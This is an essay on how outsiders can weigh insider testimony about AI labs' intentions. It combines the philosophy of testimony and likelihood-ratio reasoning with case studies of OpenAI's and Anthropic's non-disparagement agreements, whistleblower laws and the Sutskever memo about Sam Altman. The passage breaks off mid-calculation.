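# How outsiders should weigh insider testimony about an AI lab's intentions

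## What insider testimony is and how to measure its weight

Insider testimony about an AI lab is any statement about it that current or former employees, executives or board members offer to outsiders as true. It can be an interview, a resignation letter posted online or a remark on a podcast. Outsiders are people who must judge the lab without access to its documents, meetings or staff, including most journalists, regulators, job applicants and voters. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) distinguishes testimony from seeing or remembering something because testimony depends on another person's mind, both on what she observed and on her decision to share it.

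Suppose an engineer leaves a large AI company in the spring. In the autumn she tells a newspaper that the company released a model in March before its safety team had finished testing it, that colleagues who complained about such things stopped getting promotions, and that the chief executive does not care about safety and talks about it to keep regulators away. A spokesman calls her account misleading but gives no details. The engineer still owns shares in the company, which gives her a reason to praise it, but she now works for a competitor, which gives her a reason to criticize it, so it is not obvious which way to correct for bias. How much should a newspaper reader who has met none of these people change their opinion of the chief executive?

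### Acts, culture and intentions

The engineer's claim about the March release concerns an act that happened on a particular date and involved other people. There is probably a test log that would settle the matter. If she is wrong, the company can show it, so a careless falsehood is risky for her.

The claim about promotions is about the company's culture, meaning how people there usually behave and what their managers reward. No single document can prove or disprove it. The engineer knows her own team well, the neighbouring team from lunch conversations, and the rest hardly at all. In a company with several thousand staff, one team can be frightened while another is contented.

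When she turns to the chief executive's intentions, she gives a character report, which is a verdict on whether someone is honest or dishonest, well-meaning or reckless, rather than an account of something the person did. Character reports make the headlines, and they are by far the hardest kind of testimony to weigh.

Insider testimony about intentions is hard to weigh partly because insiders can't observe intentions directly. An engineer infers a leader's motives from memos, remarks and budget changes. A leader who wanted to hide an indifference to safety would hide it most carefully from the staff who care about safety, since they are the ones likely to quit over it. And if a leader tells the board one thing and the engineers another, their honest reports will contradict each other.

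A chief executive may also have mixed motives, and sincerely want safe systems, a fortune and a lead over competitors. "Does he care about safety?" then has no yes-or-no answer, and two insiders who answer it differently may agree on every fact. A better question is probably what he would give up for safety. For example, would he delay a launch by three months, and would he still do so if a competitor were about to launch?

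Events can also change a leader's intentions. A leader can promise in good faith to hold back a dangerous model and think differently three years later, when the lab has new investors and a stronger rival. An insider who left in the first year can therefore truthfully describe intentions the leader no longer has. A broken promise does not by itself show that the promise was a lie. Only the leader can observe his motive directly, but he also has the strongest interest in what the public believes about it, and he may be fooling himself.

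### Does a listener need a reason to trust?

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether listeners need a positive reason to believe what someone says, or can reasonably believe it unless they have a reason to doubt it.

David Hume held in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Confidence in a report should therefore depend on how often that kind of witness has been right about that kind of claim. Hume says it should fall when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or protest too violently, or "have an interest in what they affirm". Several of these apply to the engineer. She is a single witness, a spokesman contradicts her, and she has interests that could bias her either way.

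Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perceiving that someone spoke, remembering how such reports turned out before, and inferring that this one is probably true. But it seems to require a record that nobody has. C. A. J. Coady made this objection in 1992, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. To confirm that people mostly tell the truth, a listener would have to check reports about history, medicine and biology in person, which nobody has time to do, or rely on other people's word, which is circular.

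Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts the difficulty but denies that it matters, because a listener only has to judge whether this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, not vindicate testimony in general. A speaker is trustworthy in this sense if her statement is sincere and she is competent, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert this thing on this occasion, it would be true. The listener judges this by building a small theory of why the speaker said it, which might be alarm at what she saw, a grudge, or a wish to do her new employer a favour. The listener can assume sincerity by default, while staying alert for signs of duplicity. The listener can also assume competence on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as where they work or what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people often go wrong, the listener needs to know something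 about this speaker's abilities and circumstances. The default of competence therefore covers an insider's statement that "I worked on the March release", but not that "The chief executive does not care about safety".

Listeners may be no good at spotting signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) draws on psychological research into lie detection to argue that monitoring a speaker for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting her blindly. A defender of Fricker can answer that people screen speakers mainly by what they know about who they are and what they want, and that experiments on reading faces leave this out. If that is right, an outsider should ignore how the engineer comes across on video and look up where she worked and who pays her.

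Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust comes before experience. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would grow as experience grows, yet small children have the most of it. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he calls trust "the gift of Nature" and says that experience later restrains it. Reid, and Coady after him, hold that a listener may believe what she hears until she encounters a defeater, which is a reason that removes or weakens her justification for believing it. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives an example. A listener resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. She is justified in believing the descriptions until she looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

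Critics say that a rule of default trust lets people believe any anonymous blogger they know nothing bad about. Peter Graham, in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, defends a version that partly avoids this objection. He holds that understanding a statement always gives the listener some justification for believing it, but that this may not be enough, even when nothing counts against the statement.

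The two camps disagree less than one might expect about a speaker with a known stake. For Hume and Fricker, the stake means that the engineer's story needs more support from elsewhere, such as a document, a good record or a second witness. For Reid and Coady, the question is whether a stake is a defeater at all. Fricker helps answer it by distinguishing conditions that are strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from conditions that only cancel the right to presume she is trustworthy, so that the listener has to check. A job with a competitor is the second kind, since plenty of people change employers and go on telling the truth. If only strong evidence counted as a defeater, the listener would have to keep believing the engineer despite the new job, which seems too generous.

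Most defenders of default trust don't have to go that far. An earlier version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), bases its case for the default on ordinary exchanges such as asking for directions, and notes that listeners have special reason to doubt controversial or self-serving assertions. Nearly everything insiders say about a lab's leaders is controversial, and much of it is self-serving. The spokesman has also contradicted the engineer, and Goldman observes that default trust doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. The newspaper reader can therefore leave the old dispute unsettled, since she has to look for reasons on either theory.

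Jennifer Lackey holds that learning from testimony depends on both the listener and the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the listener needs some reasons that do not themselves come from testimony, though they need only be good enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The speaker must also actually be a reliable reporter. The listener needs stronger reasons when the speaker has a stake in the matter, as a competitor's employee does, than when the speaker is a neutral stranger. But the listener cannot control whether the speaker is reliable. A reader can weigh everything properly and still learn nothing from the engineer, because she is unreliable in a way no outsider could have noticed.

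In one of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher accurately tells her class, from the textbook, that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils come to know it though she does not believe it. An employee speaking for a company can likewise give the public knowledge by reading out test results she privately doubts. Her own opinion then matters less than the quality of her source.

Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, thinks that treating a speaker's words as evidence misses what telling is. A speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats an example from Kant. A man who packs a suitcase in front of someone gives evidence that he is leaving, which may be misleading, but he has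 not told anyone anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he has invited belief and has to answer for it. On this view, an engineer who says under her own name "I was there and this happened" gives readers an assurance that a leaked chat message does not, since nobody addressed the message to them. Owning shares does not cancel that assurance, but readers still have to judge by other means how good her word is.

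Lackey objects to Moran that if an eavesdropper knows as much about the speaker as the intended listener does, it is hard to see why the eavesdropper's belief should be any worse founded. Outsiders who read leaked messages and court exhibits are eavesdroppers, and the objection seems correct in their case. A private remark can even be better evidence than a public assurance, because the speaker was not trying to persuade the public. Moran's idea still matters in practice because readers can later hold a named speaker to her word, and she knows it.

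### Five sources of evidence, and which of them survive secrecy

Goldman writes about a layperson, or novice, who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He compares her to a juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses, who is even closer to the position of someone reading about an AI lab. He lists five sources of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The outsider lacks facts that the company keeps private, rather than the training that Goldman's novice lacks, and this changes which of the five sources are useful.

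Arguments lose the most value as evidence in a dispute about a lab's internal conduct, because almost every premise is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check it from her own knowledge. He allows that a novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other answers none. This evidence is unreliable even at best, because coaching can produce the same effect. Secrecy makes it less reliable still, since a spokesman who gives no details may have no answer or may be following legal advice. Specific testimony still deserves some weight, because an engineer who names dates, documents and meetings has made claims that somebody could later show to be false.

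Agreement adds weight only where the sources are independent, meaning that their errors do not come from a common origin. (A rumour gains nothing when a fourth person repeats it, in Goldman's example, though David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle he draws from such cases.)

Credentials still give outsiders some help. Outsiders can usually confirm that the engineer held her job, when she held it and on which team, and this supports her claim to have been near the March release. But no qualification shows that she knows what the chief executive wants.

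Interests are easier to find out about than anything else on the list, because employers, shareholdings and lawsuits often leave public traces. They also matter a good deal, even among honest people. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A gap like that can arise without any researcher lying. Often both sides of a dispute have interests, and then comparing them helps only if they clearly differ. Comparing members of a field also won't reveal a bias they all share. Critics and loyalists at AI labs have mostly built their careers on the belief that the technology is enormously important, so their agreement on that point gives an outsider rather little evidence.

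That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. A statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can assess later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone outside there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown laypeople that she knows something they don't. Insiders also make predictions that outsiders can check later. If an insider says in May that the company will drop a safety commitment by Christmas, any newspaper reader can tell in January whether that was right.

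Most insiders speak in public only once, and one prediction is too few to establish a track record. Chief executives speak often, so outsiders can compile a far longer record for them than for their critics. Outsiders can compare what the executives said with evidence of their conduct in releases, spending, contracts, filings and lobbying, all of which they can check from outside the lab.

### Access, competence and sincerity

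A listener should find out about a speaker's "abilities and opportunities to know the truth", as Goldman puts it, and whether she speaks sincerely about it. That divides a witness's reliability into access, competence and sincerity. Fricker treats access as part of competence, but with insiders it is useful to separate them, because access is the reason to listen to an insider, and the word "insider" can suggest much more access than the person had.

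Access means whether the speaker was in a position to see or hear what she describes. A first-hand report covers what she saw, heard or did, not what someone told her. An engineer who was on the release team in March would have had excellent access to the release. But if her access to the chief executive consisted of two company meetings and some gossip, she knows less about his motives than she realises.

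Competence is whether the insider could understand what she saw. She may have watched the lab release the model with half the safety team's tests unfinished, without knowing that another group had run the same tests a month earlier. Judging motives also takes competence, and nobody has ever checked whether she has it.

An insider is sincere if she believes what she says. Her interests affect her sincerity most directly, but they can also distort how she perceives events. Someone who missed a promotion may come to see everything her managers do in a bad light, and then sincerely report what she saw.

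A failure in any of the three can spoil a report, and strength in the others does not make up for it. Public argument tends to focus on sincerity. A critic's supporters ask why she would lie, and the company's supporters hint at a motive. This is often the wrong thing to argue about, because even an honest engineer can say little about what the chief executive wants if she never worked with him.

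### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio gathers these considerations into one number. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. To use it, one writes one's starting opinion as odds and multiplies:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the newspaper reader thinks it as likely as not that the company released the March model before the testing was done, so her odds are 1 to 1. She guesses that an engineer in this position would have a 30% chance of saying so publicly if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. The ratio of those chances is 3, so the engineer's statement raises her odds to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 3 divided by 4, or 75%.

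The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two chances. Chances of 3% and 1% would have given the same answer, so a report is no weaker because insiders seldom speak. The answer also depends on the starting point. A reader who had begun at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, would have arrived at 3 to 9, or 25%. This is close to Hume's view that an unusual event needs stronger testimony than a common one. He told his readers to compare how improbable the event was with how improbable it was that the witness was lying or mistaken, and to reject the more improbable of the two.

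A witness's stake mostly changes the chance of hearing the report when it is false. If the engineer's new employer would welcome the story, that chance might rise from 10% to 20%. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and the reader ends at 60%. A stake in staying silent makes testimony more credible. An employee who stands to lose a lot of money by criticising the company might do it 5% of the time if the criticism were true and 0.5% of the time if it were false. The ratio is then 10, which takes even odds to about 91%. The same reasoning lies behind costly signals, which are acts that are believable because an insincere person would lose more than they gained by them.

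If a speaker lacks access to the relevant information, the likelihood ratio is 1, because they would say the same thing whether or not it was true, and the reader's belief should not change. The ratio is also about 1 for a spokesman who would issue the same denial in either case, and for the silence of former staff whose contracts forbid them to criticise the lab.

The chance of a false report is usually the harder one to estimate. A false report can start from a lie, a mistake, a second-hand story or a journalist's oversimplification, and these chances add up. How the report reached the reader also matters. If a newspaper phones two thousand former employees before one of them calls the chief executive a fraud, the evidence is that one in two thousand said so, and a newspaper could probably find the same at almost any company.

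Nobody can measure these probabilities, and all the figures here are made up. Writing them down still helps people see what they disagree about. Two people who differ over the engineer may find that they agree about her honesty but started from different odds. Trying several values also shows which conclusions depend on a guess.

The engineer's claims deserve very different weights. She had good access to the March release, and records could refute what she says about it, so a ratio of 3 may be too low. She sees promotions in only one part of the company. Her verdict on the chief executive's motives is weaker evidence. If he cared about safety but hurried the release because he feared a competitor, she would have seen much the same things as if he did not care, since in either case he would have released the model in March and given speeches about safety. She might be 1.3 times as likely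 to reach her verdict if it is true as if it is false. That would move a reader who starts at even odds from 50% to 57% on his motives, even if the reader believes everything she says about March.

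## OpenAI's exit agreements and the silence of former staff

Most people who leave an AI lab say nothing about it in public. At OpenAI, exit agreements gave former staff a reason to keep quiet, and hardly anyone outside the company knew this until May 2024. An outsider unaware of the agreements might count the silence as mildly good news, since people who had seen something alarming would presumably mention it.

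That month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on controlling very powerful AI, both resigned. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Kelsey Piper (2024) then reported in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that OpenAI gave departing staff a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

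### What the papers required

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee begin with a letter stating that anyone with vested units must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Companies often ask for a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, but this one also banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban had no end date. The employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If OpenAI could establish a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. The employee also had to confirm that he was signing without duress. In return, he got to keep units he had already earned.

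Vox reported in a second article that in two cases the papers expired after seven days instead of 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another representative told someone who wanted two more weeks that refusing could affect their equity, and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

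One former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead said he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional chances for staff of a private company to sell their units.

The agreement still let former staff speak in one way, by giving information to state and federal agencies, although they gave up any money an agency might win for them. Regulators may therefore have heard from people who said nothing to the newspapers.

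### Altman's statement and his signature

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the exit papers should not have contained a provision about cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". According to Futurism, he also said at a company-wide meeting that he had not known about the clause.

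Four days after the apology, Vox published documents that seemed to contradict it. One was OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for a holding company that handles staff equity. It cancels a departing member's units unless that person signs a general release within 60 days. It also lets the company choose who may take part in a tender offer. Altman signed it on 10 April 2023. Piper describes finding three signatures, all Altman's, but they are a single piece of evidence because he signed the same contract in three capacities.

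The signature proves that Altman signed a contract that threatened vested equity 13 months before he said he had not known, but not that he had read the clause, which is on page 51. The clause requires a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" but does not mention criticism. The ban on criticism is in the release that staff received when they left. Other executives signed the exit papers. Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and Diane Yoon, who ran the personnel department, signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the secret agreement that Vox obtained.

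Whether Altman's statement was true therefore depends largely on what he meant by "this". If he meant the threat to equity, his statement can be true only if he signed the contract without taking in the clause, or later forgot it. If he meant that his staff were using the threat to keep former employees silent, the published documents are compatible with his account.

Altman's signature on the contract seems to be only weak evidence that he knew about the clause. If he knew, his signature would almost certainly be there, because somebody with his authority had to sign. But it would probably be there even if he didn't know, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. If those chances are, say, 95% and 70%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which would raise a reader's estimate that he knew from 50% to 58%. His denial should barely change that estimate, since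 he had reason to make it whether or not he knew.

The surrounding facts add some suspicion. Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. The provision affected what was often the largest part of employees' pay. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the contract without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly. If OpenAI had an innocent explanation, it had good reason to give it, though lawyers sometimes advise against giving any explanation.

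OpenAI could let departing employees keep their vested units but bar them from selling them. Altman's other claim, that the company had never taken back vested equity, was therefore a poor guide to what they faced, though it may well be accurate. When Piper asked whether the company's promise not to cancel equity was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a court declaration, and accused him of lying to staff about what he had known of the agreements (Sharon Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, so he had an interest in OpenAI looking bad. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that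 he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

His interests matter less here than his access. Markov could report what Altman told staff, but his grounds for calling it a lie were largely the documents that Vox had published. A reader who has already taken those documents into account should not count them again because Markov found them convincing. Markov went on to infer that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including OpenAI's commitment to its founding charter. That inference is only as strong as the first one. (OpenAI's board had already dismissed Altman briefly in November 2023, saying that he was "not consistently candid", which is a separate dispute with its own evidence.)

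### Who was free to speak

On 22 May 2024 OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It said it would also release former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Piper later wrote that these exceptions included Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. If so, the release left out some of the people with the best access to Altman.

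Outsiders still could not tell which former staff were free to criticize OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed former staff and invited them to say whether the terms still applied to them. The name comes from the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data. The company removes the notice if it receives one. The post counted over 500 people who might have signed the agreements and found only five who had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. It suggested that the company had probably not written to everyone.

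Piper disagreed in the comments. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that they had been released. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, the chance that six people picked at random had all been released would be 1 in 64. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, but they are hardly the ones a company would choose to release first. Piper's evidence seems stronger than the lack of announcements, because released staff had ordinary reasons to keep quiet. One man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce his release, then noticed that he was still barred from acknowledging that the obligation had ever existed. He asked the personnel department for permission and got it. Others did not want to join a public controversy, or worried that the company could still retaliate.

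It is also unclear how much the clause had restrained people. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought some might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed it. Beth Barnes, who had also signed and now led research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person observed inside the company. A non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. Barnes also mentioned informal pressure, such as labs becoming less willing to collaborate, and researchers' wish to appear neutral.

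The exit papers support her on confidentiality. They define secret information to include the company's strategies, policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". When OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement, it left confidentiality in place. A former employee can now say she does not trust Altman, but she may be in breach if she describes the meeting that made her distrust him. Confidentiality therefore pushes former staff to describe people's character rather than particular acts, and claims about character are harder to check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised a similar explanation for the thin allegations that accompanied the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024.

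### Anthropic's severance agreements

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose. He said his information was private and that he knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, in *Hey all, Anthropic cofounder here*, replied that nobody had ever risked losing vested equity for criticising Anthropic. But he confirmed that the company had put non-disparagement terms by default into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing these terms since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns.

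Habryka's claim began as a second-hand report from an unnamed source, which deserved little weight by itself. McCandlish's reply made it much more credible, because a company has little reason to admit to such terms if it never used them.

McCandlish had also written that anyone who had signed such an agreement "is free to state that fact", and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements "were unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this looked like "a straightforward lie", since the agreements he knew of plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit about this, and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. McCandlish later said that the company was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that he had meant everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

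The sentence was good news for former staff because it released them, but it was misleading at best as a description of the old contracts. Nanda is an excellent witness on that point because he was describing a document he had signed. But his testimony does not show that McCandlish, who may have been relying on a colleague's summary, knew what the contracts said. The same gap appears in Altman's case. Documents can show fairly easily that an executive's statement was wrong, but they seldom show that he knew it was.

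### The arithmetic of silence

How much should an outsider conclude when nobody complains publicly? Suppose 100 people have left a lab, and 10 of them have a serious complaint if the lab is good, or 50 if it is bad. Suppose each person with a complaint decides independently whether to make it public.

If half of the complainants speak, a good lab has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing nothing from any of its 10, which is ½ multiplied by itself 10 times. A bad lab needs 50 people to stay quiet, and the chance of that is about 1 in a quadrillion. Silence would then favour the good lab by about a trillion to 1. At lower rates of speaking, the advantage shrinks quickly:

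| Share of complainants who speak | Chance of total silence at a good lab | Chance of total silence at a bad lab | Likelihood ratio in favour of the good lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost zero | about 1 trillion |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 68 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 7.8 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2.2 |

At a rate of 2%, silence raises someone's estimate from 50% to only 69%. A threat to people's savings could plausibly push the rate that low.

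Before May 2024 most outsiders did not know about the threat and might have assumed that complainants spoke fairly freely, but even a slight suspicion of a secret contract should have made them cautious. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 99% chance that half of complainants speak and a 1% chance that a secret contract has cut the share to 2%, and that these chances are the same for good and bad labs. Total silence then favours the good lab by only 2.5 to 1, because complete silence is so unlikely when people are free to talk that a hidden contract becomes the best explanation for it.

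Silence can count against a lab. If 10% of good labs and 50% of bad labs used such contracts, total silence would favour the lab being bad by 2.2 to 1. Nobody knows the real percentages, though, and a cautious lawyer might draft a harsh contract at either kind of lab.

A lone critic is just as hard to interpret if we don't know how freely people can speak. If half of those with complaints speak, hearing from exactly one is strong evidence that the lab is good, because a bad lab would have produced about 25 critics. If only 2% speak, a single critic is evidence for a bad lab over a good one, by about 2.2 to 1. These figures don't take into account what the critics say.

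The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful. Former colleagues talk to one another and fear legal action from the same company. If one person speaks without suffering for it, several others may follow, so both silence and a burst of criticism can be weaker evidence for an outsider than the number of people suggests.

### Contented leavers rarely make the news

When former staff do speak, the bias can run the other way. A newspaper has little reason to quote someone who worked at a lab for three years, found the managers decent and left to be nearer her parents. Suppose half of the complainants in the example speak, and outsiders also hear from 2% of the contented leavers. They would hear from 5 critics and about 2 supporters of the good lab, and from 25 critics and 1 supporter of the bad one. Critics are the majority in both cases, so it is a mistake to judge a lab by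 whether most former employees in the news are unhappy.

The number of critics is more useful, but only when compared with the number of people who left. On the same assumptions, a good lab with 1,000 departures would produce 50 critics, twice as many as a bad lab with 100 departures.

OpenAI's record is hard to interpret for this reason. Markov was one of 12 former employees who asked to join the court case in April 2025, nearly a year after the company began releasing people. That is about 2% of the 500 or so on the LessWrong list, although others had criticised the company elsewhere. If 10% of the 500 had a serious complaint, about a quarter of them signed; if half did, about one in 20 signed. Both seem believable, so the 12 signatures are weak evidence of which kind of lab OpenAI is. A reporter who phoned 30 former employees chosen at random would learn more about how common complaints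 are than one who waited for unhappy people to call.

### What protects and restrains speakers now

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of these models can't use contracts or retaliation to stop them from reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The protection doesn't cover interviews with newspapers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

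Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect people at AI companies across the country who report security flaws, dangers or violations of federal law to their employer, regulators or Congress. No contract could waive these protections. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

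The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects former workers as well as current ones. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. However, many of the people who know most about the leading labs work in California, and it is less clear how much the directive would help them.

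Outsiders know less about the restrictions at other labs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to non-compete clauses lasting up to a year. Such clauses delay a move to a rival. They do not forbid criticism, but someone still on the payroll may prefer to wait before speaking. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him he would lose his job unless he deleted a post ranking its model below some competitors' models.

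In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company, because her severance agreement included a non-disparagement clause. The book was mostly not about AI, but the case is relevant to Hilton's view that enforcing such an agreement would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, because Meta enforced its clause despite how that would look.

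The new laws mainly protect reports to officials about dangers and violations. The public may never see those reports, and will still hear mostly from people who speak without that protection. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to report each year, in anonymous and aggregated form, on the whistleblower disclosures received under it, so outsiders should at least have some record of complaints that never reached a newspaper.

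## The Sutskever memo and the problem of a single source

Some insiders write their complaints about a lab's leaders for a few colleagues, not for regulators or newspapers. In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, sent three other directors a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. He returned to the job five days later, after employees had signed a letter demanding it.

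Outsiders learned how Sutskever put the memo together only because Elon Musk sued. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing lab, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 1 October 2025 lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that much of the memo came from one person, Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer.

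### How Sutskever compiled the memo

Sutskever had already told three directors who did not work for OpenAI (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) what he thought of Altman. One of them, probably D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the directors a memo criticizing Brockman.

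Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The memo was private, but he wrote it to persuade the three people whose votes he needed, which gave him a reason to leave out anything that helped Altman. That motive doesn't make the memo false, since someone who had honestly concluded that his boss was a liar would probably have written much the same thing.

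Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked him where he had got several of the charges.

| Charge against Altman | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| He had to leave Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, over similar behaviour | Murati told him what Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told her | Lightcap |
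| He lied about a colleague's opinion on whether a new model needed a safety review | Murati's account and screenshots | Jason Kwon, the colleague |
| He set Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, against Murati | Murati told him | Amodei |
| He retaliated against Murati for criticising him | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between them |
| He told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another research leader, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Pachocki |

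Sutskever had not asked Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon. "It didn't occur to me," he said, and he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". He did not cite secrecy, which would have been a respectable reason, since any of the three might have warned Altman. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two other employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, so he seems to have meant at least parts of it as leads to follow up. He did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

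Eddy was working for OpenAI and had reason to pick the weakest charges, so some of the pages she skipped may have better support. Of the charges in the table, only the last came from what Sutskever had heard himself. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived Altman's conflicting statements as lying, his lawyer objected and Sutskever never answered. Altman might have lied to one of the two men, or he might have changed his mind between conversations.

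Sutskever's answers about the safety review are easy to quote selectively. Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review of GPT-4 Turbo. He replied that he thought he knew at the time, through second-hand knowledge, but in hindsight he had not known. She asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said "No", and that he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

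Sutskever had found no evidence that Murati was wrong, but he had realised that he had less reason to be certain than he once thought. This weakens the support for the charge, but it isn't evidence that the charge is false. A defender of Altman could quote only Sutskever's last remark to make it sound like a retraction, and a critic could quote only the "No" to make him sound as sure as ever. He also called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", which seems about right.

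### Counting sources instead of charges

How much the memo's fifty-two pages of charges should persuade a reader depends on how many people the charges came from, even if the length makes the evidence look extensive.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Murati is reliable about Altman, meaning that she makes these charges if they are true and doesn't make them if they are false. Suppose that otherwise, perhaps because she resents him or misreads him, she would make them half the time whether or not they were true. Then:

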